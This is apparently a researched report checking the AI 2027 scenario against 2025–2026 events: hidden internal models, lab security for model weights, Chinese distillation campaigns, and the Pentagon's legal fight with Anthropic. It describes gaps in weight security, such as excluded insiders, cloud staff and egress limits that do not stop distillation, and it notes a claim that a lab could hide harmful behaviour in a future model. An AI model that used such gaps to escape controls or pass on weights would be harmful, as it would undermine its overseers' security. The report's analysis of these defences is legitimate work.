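Two of these rows depend on matching an unreleased model to a public one. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reports that Google planned to give its olympiad model to trusted testers first and then to subscribers to Ultra, its most expensive plan. Google later described the public Deep Think as building on the variants that had won gold. A comment on *DeepSeek v3.2 Is Okay And Cheap But Slow* points out that this wording leaves open whether the public version can do as well. OpenAI's olympiad model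 is even harder to trace. After GPT-5 came out, the OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek promised a "much better version" in the coming months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*, so OpenAI may never release the version it first announced.

The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is an inference by a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 two months and 12 days after Opus 4.5, and the reader doubted that the company already had Opus 4.6 when it released Opus 4.5. The reader speculated that the usual wait for the best coding models is only about a month. In an unsigned reply, someone who was apparently one of the scenario's authors agreed and regretted leaving the point out of the post. Neither offered evidence from inside Anthropic.

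Kokotajlo's three to nine months end at the announcement, but the lags in the table end at general release, so they test his guess unevenly. Releasing a model to the public also reveals it, so if Opus 4.6 went from first existence to release in under 73 days, its announcement also came sooner than he guessed. The wait of almost four months for o3 falls inside his range but does not support his guess, because OpenAI had already announced the model when the wait began. Of the six, only the olympiad model comes with some evidence of how long a capability existed before the announcement, and that evidence suggests two months or less.

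The table also leaves out models that labs have never mentioned, so it leans towards models that labs wanted people to hear about. If a lab used a strong model for a year and then retired it without mentioning it, the lag would be longer than any listed here but would not appear in the table. The same table compiled in early March 2026 would have omitted Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff were already using.

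### Why close competition shortens the lag

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* scenario predicted that the lead between the top American companies in 2025 would be three to nine months. The group's own review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that it was zero to two months.

If a lab finishes a new model in January and its rivals are six months behind, it can keep the model for its own researchers until July and still sell the previous one, which is as good as anything else on the market. If its rivals are one month behind, customers can buy an equally good model elsewhere by February, and the lab loses sales for every further month it waits. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 under the same pressure, but a real lab, with a lead of two months at most, would have to release its model much sooner.

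Labs have also been releasing models more often, as the AI Futures Project noted. The group thinks GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably all came from the same base model through different further training. A lab that works this way can release each improvement when it is ready, so it has less reason to wait for one large advance and less time to build a hidden lead.

Downloadable models add to the pressure to release quickly. The best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that combines many tests into one index. A lab that withholds a model for longer than that may find something comparable available free. This happened with OpenAI's olympiad result. Four months after OpenAI announced it, in November 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2 for anyone to download.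 DeepSeek said the model had matched OpenAI's score by solving five of the six 2025 problems (*DeepSeek Pushes Open-Source Math AI to Olympiad Heights*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2025).

DeepSeek's result was somewhat easier to achieve because the problems and their solutions had been public since July. The two models were also close on the advanced part of a separate test of olympiad-style proofs, where DeepSeek's model scored 61.9% and Google's gold-medal model 65.7%, according to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek’s latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*.

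One weakness of the argument from competition is that outsiders judge who is ahead mostly from models they can use. If one lab had a secret model five months ahead of anything on sale, the public lead could still appear to be zero to two months. A small public lead is therefore good evidence that holding a model back loses sales, but much weaker evidence that no lab is doing it. Labs are also ahead in different areas, which is why the same reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no single company was in the lead any longer. A lab well ahead in coding could keep a coding model to itself for longer than its overall position would suggest.

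The lag between finishing a model and releasing it had apparently been falling even before *AI 2027* came out. The scenario's forecasting supplement cited a rumour that OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after finishing its pretraining, and a statement by xAI that Grok 3 had taken one month. The supplement used this trend to argue that AI progress was speeding up. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* replied that the trend implies the opposite. Suppose a lab releases two models 12 months apart, the first seven months after finishing it and the second after one month. The lab finished them 18 months apart, so the release dates make progress look faster than it was. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

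### What holds a release back

The olympiad model was expensive to run. OpenAI said it used substantial computing power while answering, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. A company can justify that expense for six problems that bring it publicity. Offering the same computing power to millions of customers would take chips away from training and cheaper products, and most customers do not need olympiad proofs. Tworek gave another reason, that public releases now have to be highly polished. He also said OpenAI had never released a narrowly focused model, so one that excelled mainly at proofs would have needed broader work first.

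Safety testing takes time too, but labs do not always wait for it to finish. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it said it had dealt with a weakness in the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI had not been able to confirm that the final version was secure.

Labs also have a reason to wait because releasing a model helps competitors copy it. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes a repeating cycle in which one lab releases an advance and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and close the gap. Distillation is the most direct way to copy a model, and outsiders can't do it to a model the lab hasn't released. Google has complained that someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to find out how it works, according to Fast Company Middle East.

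Releasing a model early lets rivals copy it sooner, but a lab that waits may be overtaken by rivals who develop a similar model independently. In 2025, labs seem to have feared being overtaken more than being copied when they released everyday products such as GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. They held back their most expensive reasoning models for longer because of cost and the need for polish.

### The size of the gap in early 2026

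Two pieces of research in February 2026 show that OpenAI had stronger models than it was selling, at least in mathematics and physics. In the first, according to Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), GPT-5.2, which anyone could use, proposed a new formula in particle physics, and an internal OpenAI model then proved it. The formula describes how gluons, the particles that bind quarks together, scatter in a case where physicists had long assumed the answer was zero. The use of the internal model for the proof suggests that it was better at proofs, though GPT-5.2 might also have succeeded.

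The second was First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems that 11 mathematicians posed on 5 February, with a week to solve them. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten and published its attempts on 20 February in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, claimed six likely solutions and then withdrew one, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. In both cases OpenAI chose to disclose that the model existed, so the public knew about the gap even though it could not use the model. In the scenario, the public falls behind in understanding as well as access.

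*My picture of the present in AI* (2026) gives a rare estimate of how far labs' internal models were ahead of their public ones at software work. It uses the "time horizon" from the testing organisation METR, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. At the start of April 2026, the best public models had a horizon of a bit over one hour at 80% reliability. Its guess for the best internal models was a bit under two hours.

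That difference is less than one doubling, which took about four months according to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), so the internal models would have been less than four months ahead. The estimate is one person's guess, made just before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the author revised some views afterwards. The author also warned that niche tasks increasingly determine scores on this test.

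The same essay raises the possibility that Anthropic's best public models were more useful to engineers than OpenAI's best internal ones. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain leads the field and its internal model is better than anything anyone can buy.

The evidence supports a mild version of the prediction that a gap between unreleased and released models would appear by early 2026. OpenAI had unreleased models that were better at research mathematics, and the best guess for coding is that unreleased models led by a few months or less. The gap also appeared about when the scenario predicted, even though AI progress was slower than the scenario assumed. The scenario's writers judged that progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that speed, the ten months from April 2025 to early 2026 would have taken about 15, which would have put the gap in the summer of 2026.

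## Security against theft, May 2025 to November 2026

A lab with a stronger model than its rivals can lose that advantage if the model is stolen. In his security forecast for *AI 2027*, Dean expected the leading American labs to stay at SL2, which protects only against opportunistic hackers, until 2026, and then to reach SL3 for their model weights. In the scenario, the fictional lab OpenBrain reaches SL3 by mid-2026.

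According to Anthropic's detailed published accounts of its defences, it had most of what SL3 requires in May 2025, but it did not promise to stop insiders who work with the weights. No theft of a frontier lab's weights had become public by 6 December 2026. According to American agencies, Chinese companies have instead copied the abilities of American models by collecting their outputs.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

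Anthropic has its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASL), which is separate from RAND's. Until May 2025 it ran all its models under ASL-2, whose security measures aimed to stop opportunistic thieves. It released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the company had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the higher standard, but wanted to test and improve the protections before a model clearly needed them.

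Dean had expected labs to tighten security once their models sped up AI research, but Anthropic tightened its security because it was worried that a thief could run Opus 4 without its safeguards and perhaps get sustained help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That risk can arise long before AI transforms a lab's research, which may explain why Anthropic acted earlier than Dean expected.

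Anthropic put more than 100 new controls in place, according to its report on the standard. An employee who wants access to the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission soon expires. Staff computers run only approved software. Changes to sensitive code need extra review.

Anthropic described one control, a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, as more experimental. Dean had called setting such limits the main challenge in reaching SL3 and expected labs to take it on in 2026. Anthropic started a year earlier with preliminary limits, which it expected to lower over time until taking the weights unnoticed became very difficult.

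About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or closely related jobs, just within the 5–10% its standard had anticipated. The scenario gives OpenBrain about the same share at the start of 2026, when it puts the company at SL2, so the share of staff working on security is a weak indicator of the security level a lab has reached.

ASL-3 covers some groups of attackers and explicitly excludes others. The table lists each group, as Anthropic described it in 2025 and 2026, with the RAND security level at which a lab should be able to stop that group.

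| Attacker | Covered by ASL-3? | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | Yes | SL2 or SL3 |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes | SL3 |
| State-backed hackers who do not single out Anthropic | Yes | No exact match |
| Insiders without access to systems that process the weights | Yes | SL3 |
| Insiders who have such access or can request it | No | SL3 |
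| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources | No | Roughly SL4 |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No | SL4 or SL5 |

ASL-3 falls short of SL3 because SL3 requires protection against insiders, including disgruntled employees who already have access. Dean had rated Anthropic at SL2 because so many of its staff worked with the weights, so by his reasoning the company could have all 100 controls working and still be at SL2. The two-person rule makes theft harder for a lone researcher, but Anthropic does not claim it would stop a determined one.

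Staff at cloud companies present a similar problem. Anthropic runs its models on computers belonging to Amazon and Google, which also build competing models. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the standard requires Anthropic to keep these companies' employees out and that its measures do not.

Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, which should stop a technician who can reach the machines but has no permission to handle the weights. Partner staff who do have that permission would then count as sophisticated insiders, whom the standard excludes. How much this matters depends on how many people at the cloud companies have that permission. The number is not public, and could be a few dozen or several hundred.

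Outside auditors reviewed Anthropic's initial design for the ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. The company also holds general security certificates, some of which required audits. These certificates show that a company manages security in an orderly way, but not that it could keep out the attackers in RAND's SL3.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also tightened its security. The newspaper's sources were several unnamed people close to the company, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025). OpenAI had begun to vet staff more carefully and installed biometric checks in its offices. It kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved an internet connection, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*.

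OpenAI restricted information by project, a practice it called "information tenting", which helps protect algorithmic secrets. While the company was developing o1, an early reasoning model, employees could discuss it only with colleagues who had clearance for the project.

Dean had expected little change of this kind through 2026, and thought DeepSeek's progress would make security seem less urgent. It apparently had the opposite effect at OpenAI. OpenAI sped up its security work after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, because it suspected DeepSeek of training on OpenAI's outputs. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* quotes a person close to OpenAI's security team as saying the episode "prompted OpenAI to be much more rigorous". City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that OpenAI said it was not responding to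 any specific breach.

If the report is accurate, Dean was wrong about how at least one leading lab would react to DeepSeek, though he may still have been right about how secure that lab was. OpenAI did not assign these measures a RAND level, and no outside assessor has published a test of them. Some of the measures also predate the DeepSeek episode, since OpenAI released o1 in 2024.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale. Its 2025 versions recommend security broadly in line with SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or hacking, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These are targets for models with particular abilities, not evidence of the level Google has reached. No public assessment has established whether Google was already at SL3, as Dean thought possible.

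Other companies have made commitments about weights too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found provisions on weight security in 11 published frameworks.

### What Anthropic claimed in 2026

In its first periodic risk report, published in February 2026, Anthropic said its security program protected weights against "most non-state attackers". Sophisticated insiders and state hackers with new methods remained out of scope. Anthropic wrote that defending against them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The report listed ten main controls, including the data limits and the two-person rule from 2025. Other controls required staff with special privileges to verify their identity every hour, and rejected requests from unapproved locations even with a valid password or key.

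In an April 2026 update on the risks of Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The company did not think these errors made the model seriously dangerous, but it said the same standard of rigour would not be enough for more capable models.

Anthropic's claim about the security of its weights had hardly changed by August 2026. Its second risk report again excluded sophisticated insiders and well-equipped state attackers from the claim, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet keep such attackers out. If that is right, no lab had reached SL4, which fits the scenario, where OpenBrain reaches roughly SL4 only in May 2027. But Anthropic knows its own defences far better than those of its rivals. It also left its caveats on six of the ten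 controls out of the public version, without identifying the six.

Outside reviewers have not filled this gap. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request an outside review of a risk report but did not in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed part of the February report, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined the risks from AI that automates research and did not assess the protection of the weights.

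Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it claims to have achieved. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that version 3 of the company's safety framework proposes that labs protect themselves even against their own chief executives, and that it cites RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4).

Anthropic aims to make a "strong majority" of the improvements on an internal list by 1 July 2027, according to its Frontier Safety Roadmap. This is part of a large effort to harden its systems against theft and tampering. In October 2026 the company added the physical security of data centres to the goal because it was building more of its own.

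The roadmap also describes tests of isolated networks, which have no connection to the outside world. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that such networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built a prototype and used it for real work to measure how much productivity fell. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, though it had not focused on the physical security they would need.

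These dates leave little time for delays. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, some months before its deadline for hardening its systems. In *AI 2027*, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027.

The leading lab was forecast to reach SL3 for weights by mid-2026, and the public evidence does not settle whether it did. Anthropic claims protection against most of the attackers SL3 includes, and made that claim a year before the forecast date, but the threat from insiders could mean it is still at SL2. OpenAI and Google have made no detailed public claim to compare with the forecast. Dean seems to have been right about the broad direction for weights, but too pessimistic about when labs would begin.

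### Leaks and intrusions in 2026

The known incidents of 2026 involved information about models or unauthorised use of them, and none involved a copy of the weights. On 26 March, Fortune reported that Anthropic had accidentally left draft material about its unreleased Mythos model in publicly accessible online storage. The drafts described large improvements in coding, reasoning and cybersecurity, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic's Reported 'Mythos' Leak Exposed an Unreleased Model* (2026). Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and that a limited number of customers were testing it.

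The following month Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had used its models without permission. They worked for companies that label data and rate answers for Anthropic, and had obtained a key to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August risk report, the company cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. Nobody took weights or customer data, or entered the core network.

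Bloomberg also reported that an unauthorised group had used Mythos Preview through a contractor, which may have been the same incident. According to AI Productivity, the report relied on one unnamed source and did not establish what the group had asked the model or obtained from it.

The contractors used one of Anthropic's strongest models without reaching its weights, so the separation between using a model and holding its weights worked. But Anthropic did not discover the intrusion by itself. About 50,000 people had access through its human feedback platforms, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted them. Anthropic concluded that before April 2026 a dangerous person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

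In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The case shows that Dean's worry about staff is realistic, but one indictment is not enough to judge his estimate of about 20 compromised employees at the leading lab in 2026.

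Aschenbrenner predicted that the key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China by June 2026. That prediction also remains unsettled, because no one has publicly traced an important method to a leak. A lab might also miss a theft of weights or keep quiet about one, so the absence of a known theft is only moderate evidence that none has happened. The scenario's date for the theft of Agent-2 has not yet arrived.

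### The dispute over distillation

The labs' complaints about distillation predate the scenario. According to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not comment.

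In early 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic accused several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling their models on a large scale. Google reported similar attempts against Gemini. The White House issued a memo in April about "industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign organisations, mainly in China. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

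On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a more detailed joint advisory. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). The advisory also identified which American models each company had targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

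The agencies accepted distillation as a legitimate research technique (Intelligence Community News, *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*). A lab may distil its own large model to make a cheaper one, for example. They objected to companies using deception to copy abilities from someone else's model. They advised American labs to get better at detecting unusual use, to share intelligence with one another and with cloud companies, and to alter answers subtly when they suspected copying (MeriTalk). A lab that altered its answers this way would give worse ones to any paying customer it wrongly suspected.

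Chinese officials have also defended distillation itself, calling it a standard technique in talks with the United States in July 2026, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). This is compatible with the embassy's denial in April, since China could deny an organised campaign while accepting that its companies distil models. The main disagreement is still whether Chinese companies may distil the models of a company that forbids it.

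The evidence that Chinese developers use the outputs of American models is stronger than the evidence of how much they gain from them. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on those outputs, a practice known as distillation. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

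The American agencies lean towards the first view. They treat the scale of the copying as a sign that it is central to China's AI industrial policy, according to CyberScoop. But the scale of this effort does not show how much it improved the Chinese models. Measuring that would require training the same Chinese model with and without the American outputs, and no such comparison is public for the six companies' leading models. DeepSeek has also published improvements in model design that it would not have gained by copying answers.

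Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in the April memo that the advantage might not last. Axios reports that companies that depend on distillation could find it harder to keep up as labs get better at detecting and blocking it. If distillation is only one factor, blocking it would slow Chinese labs less than the official who spoke to Reuters would expect.

### Why the scenario's theft took the weights

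In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain does not sell access to Agent-2, so China cannot distil it by training a model on its outputs and has to steal the weights to get its abilities. In 2025 and 2026, the real labs put most of their strong models on sale within months, so competitors could collect outputs from something close to the best model without stealing any weights.

Limits on outgoing data help protect weights but do little against distillation. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if someone collects about 10,000 transcripts or more and trains a model on them that does clearly better at coding, hacking or biology. If each transcript contained 10,000 tokens, the whole collection would be about 400 megabytes of text, while two terabytes of weights are 5,000 times as large. The text also leaves through the same connection as every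 other customer's answers, so the lab cannot close that connection and stay in business.

Distillation gives the copier less than theft would. A company that distils a model needs a reasonably good model of its own and the chips to train it, and it gets only the abilities that show up in the answers it collects. How much it gets may depend on how the original model was built. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to work through long tasks, and transcripts of those tasks may pass on much of the skill, but knowledge that a very large model gained in pretraining is harder to collect one answer at a time.

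Labs can make their outputs less useful to copy. Since Claude Opus 4, Anthropic has by default shown users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. For Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, a smaller model also shortens and rewrites the comments Fable 5 makes between steps of a task. Anthropic tested these measures by training other models on real transcripts. The measures clearly reduced what those models learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. The company described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them.

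Withholding a model prevents this kind of copying but gives a rival more reason to steal the weights. In its August report, Anthropic expected that stealing the weights would also become relatively more attractive as it checked customers more strictly and made outputs harder to copy.

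## Defence contracts and the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, July 2025 to November 2026

In *AI 2027*, the Department of Defense begins to expand its direct contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026, and the company tries to stay on good terms with the White House. In reality, the department signed contracts with four frontier labs in the summer of 2025, more than a year earlier. In March 2026 it declared one of the four, Anthropic, a risk to national security after they failed to agree on how the military could use Anthropic's models. OpenAI, meanwhile, expanded its work for the department, as the scenario had predicted for OpenBrain.

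### The contracts of 2025

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The total reaches $800 million only if the office exercises every option. According to Intelligence Community News' *CDAO partners with frontier AI companies*, the companies were to develop "agentic" workflows, in which AI carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision, for a variety of missions. OpenAI's contract had become public a month earlier (Breaking Defense, 2025).

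Google was less discreet about its contract than OpenBrain is. A vice president at Google Public Sector publicised it the same day (Kelly, 2025). A more important difference is that the Pentagon offered four competitors the same amount instead of favouring one leader.

Anthropic already had a close relationship with the government. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic had also obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the source for these details and gives the fullest account of the dispute that followed.

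### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, for example, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were only contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

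In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a lawful use could still be an abuse. Better models might resolve the concern about reliability, but they would make the concern about surveillance more serious.

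Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have blocked little that the department planned. But the department rejected a supplier's right to set limits beyond the law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered on 9 January that every AI contract include the words "any lawful use".

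As an example of the problem, Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly depend on such a call. For Anthropic, the proposal was a concession, because it allowed for exceptions to an otherwise fixed prohibition.

### The ultimatum and the ban

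Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he said, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

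In *AI 2027*, the government plans in August 2027 to use the same act on the data centres of OpenBrain's rivals. According to a note in the scenario, resistance from the companies' chief executives would create a political and legal nightmare, though the government might win them over by involving them. Hegseth threatened a leading lab with the act 18 months earlier, to get its model on his terms, but then chose the other option. FutureSearch counts the threat as a parallel. It does show that officials considered using the act against an AI company, but not that they planned to concentrate computing power in one lab.

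Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon President Trump called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth said he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with the company, even if unrelated to defence. Neither man cited any legal authority, according to the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026).

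The formal designation followed on 3 March. Anthropic received the letter on 4 March, the same day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Treasury and the State Department quickly moved to end their use of Anthropic's products, and the Department of Homeland Security planned to block its staff from accessing them. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

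The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 alone. The government therefore had far more leverage over the lab through its ability to scare away other customers than through its own purchases.

### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. According to FutureSearch, OpenAI accepted the terms Anthropic had refused, which would mean allowing all lawful uses.

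The agreement may still contain other kinds of safeguards. OpenAI and the department reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He also accused both of lying about the issues. The memo is weak evidence of how well the layer works, because Amodei runs OpenAI's main rival and had just lost the Pentagon's business. But it suggests that OpenAI sought some protection while giving up the right to prohibit particular lawful uses.

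Some of OpenAI's own employees, along with employees of Google, filed a court brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different laws to designate it, according to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). Both laws let the government exclude suppliers that might compromise government systems. According to Lawfare, one covers Defense Department contracts, and the other could extend to contracts across the whole government. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers.

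| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | US District Court for the Northern District of California | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act on supply-chain security |
| Other measures at issue | Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | None |
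| First decision | 26 March: the judge suspends all the measures | 8 April: the judges leave the designation in force |
| Main decision | 27 August: Anthropic wins on most claims | 25 September: the Pentagon wins, 2 to 1 |

After the first two decisions, Anthropic could not work for the Pentagon but could still work for other agencies, MeriTalk reported in April. Defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere. The later rulings appear not to have changed this.

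### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin had to decide whether the government punished Anthropic for its speech. The company first had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government then had to show that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

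Government lawyers argued that a disagreement over contract terms is not protected speech. They also pointed out that Amodei had spoken publicly about AI safety for years without consequences, and that the government acted only when Anthropic refused the contract. They said the refusal and a few earlier incidents had destroyed the department's trust. In one of those incidents, an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

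Lin found that the evidence pointed to the public criticism instead. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while the government praised its work and gave it security clearances. The government's records showed no supply-chain concern until the dispute reached the press. In a four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He wrote the memo one working day after Hegseth had announced the designation. Amodei had also told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the operation.

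Michael's main technical claim in the memo, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, also failed. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version.

This was a better argument, because nobody can fully inspect what a large model has learned. But the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and the government offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other lab's opaque model, so its only remaining argument was distrust of the company.

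Lin ruled that distrust alone did not meet § 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk, which is the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She reasoned that an adversary planning sabotage would hide it, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She also considered the threat to use the Defense Production Act inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, since it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. Michael's email about being close to a deal, and later talks between the White House and Anthropic about using Mythos Preview, were further evidence against such a fear.

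The Pentagon had also failed to follow the procedures the law required. Hegseth stated that no less intrusive measure would work, but the record did not show that he had considered any. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. The government also acted without giving Anthropic a chance to respond, which violated the company's right to due process.

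The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorised it. Lin sided with the government on one main point, finding that Anthropic had not shown that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers. Lin also left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argued against Lin's decision. He agreed that invoking national security cannot end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful uses. This argument supports buying from another supplier more than it supports barring agencies with no military role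 from using Anthropic's products, or barring contractors from unrelated business with the company.

### The appeals court ruling

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the ruling a "resounding victory for military readiness".

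At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that Hegseth had to look for a less damaging measure first. The lawyer said the government could simply not buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

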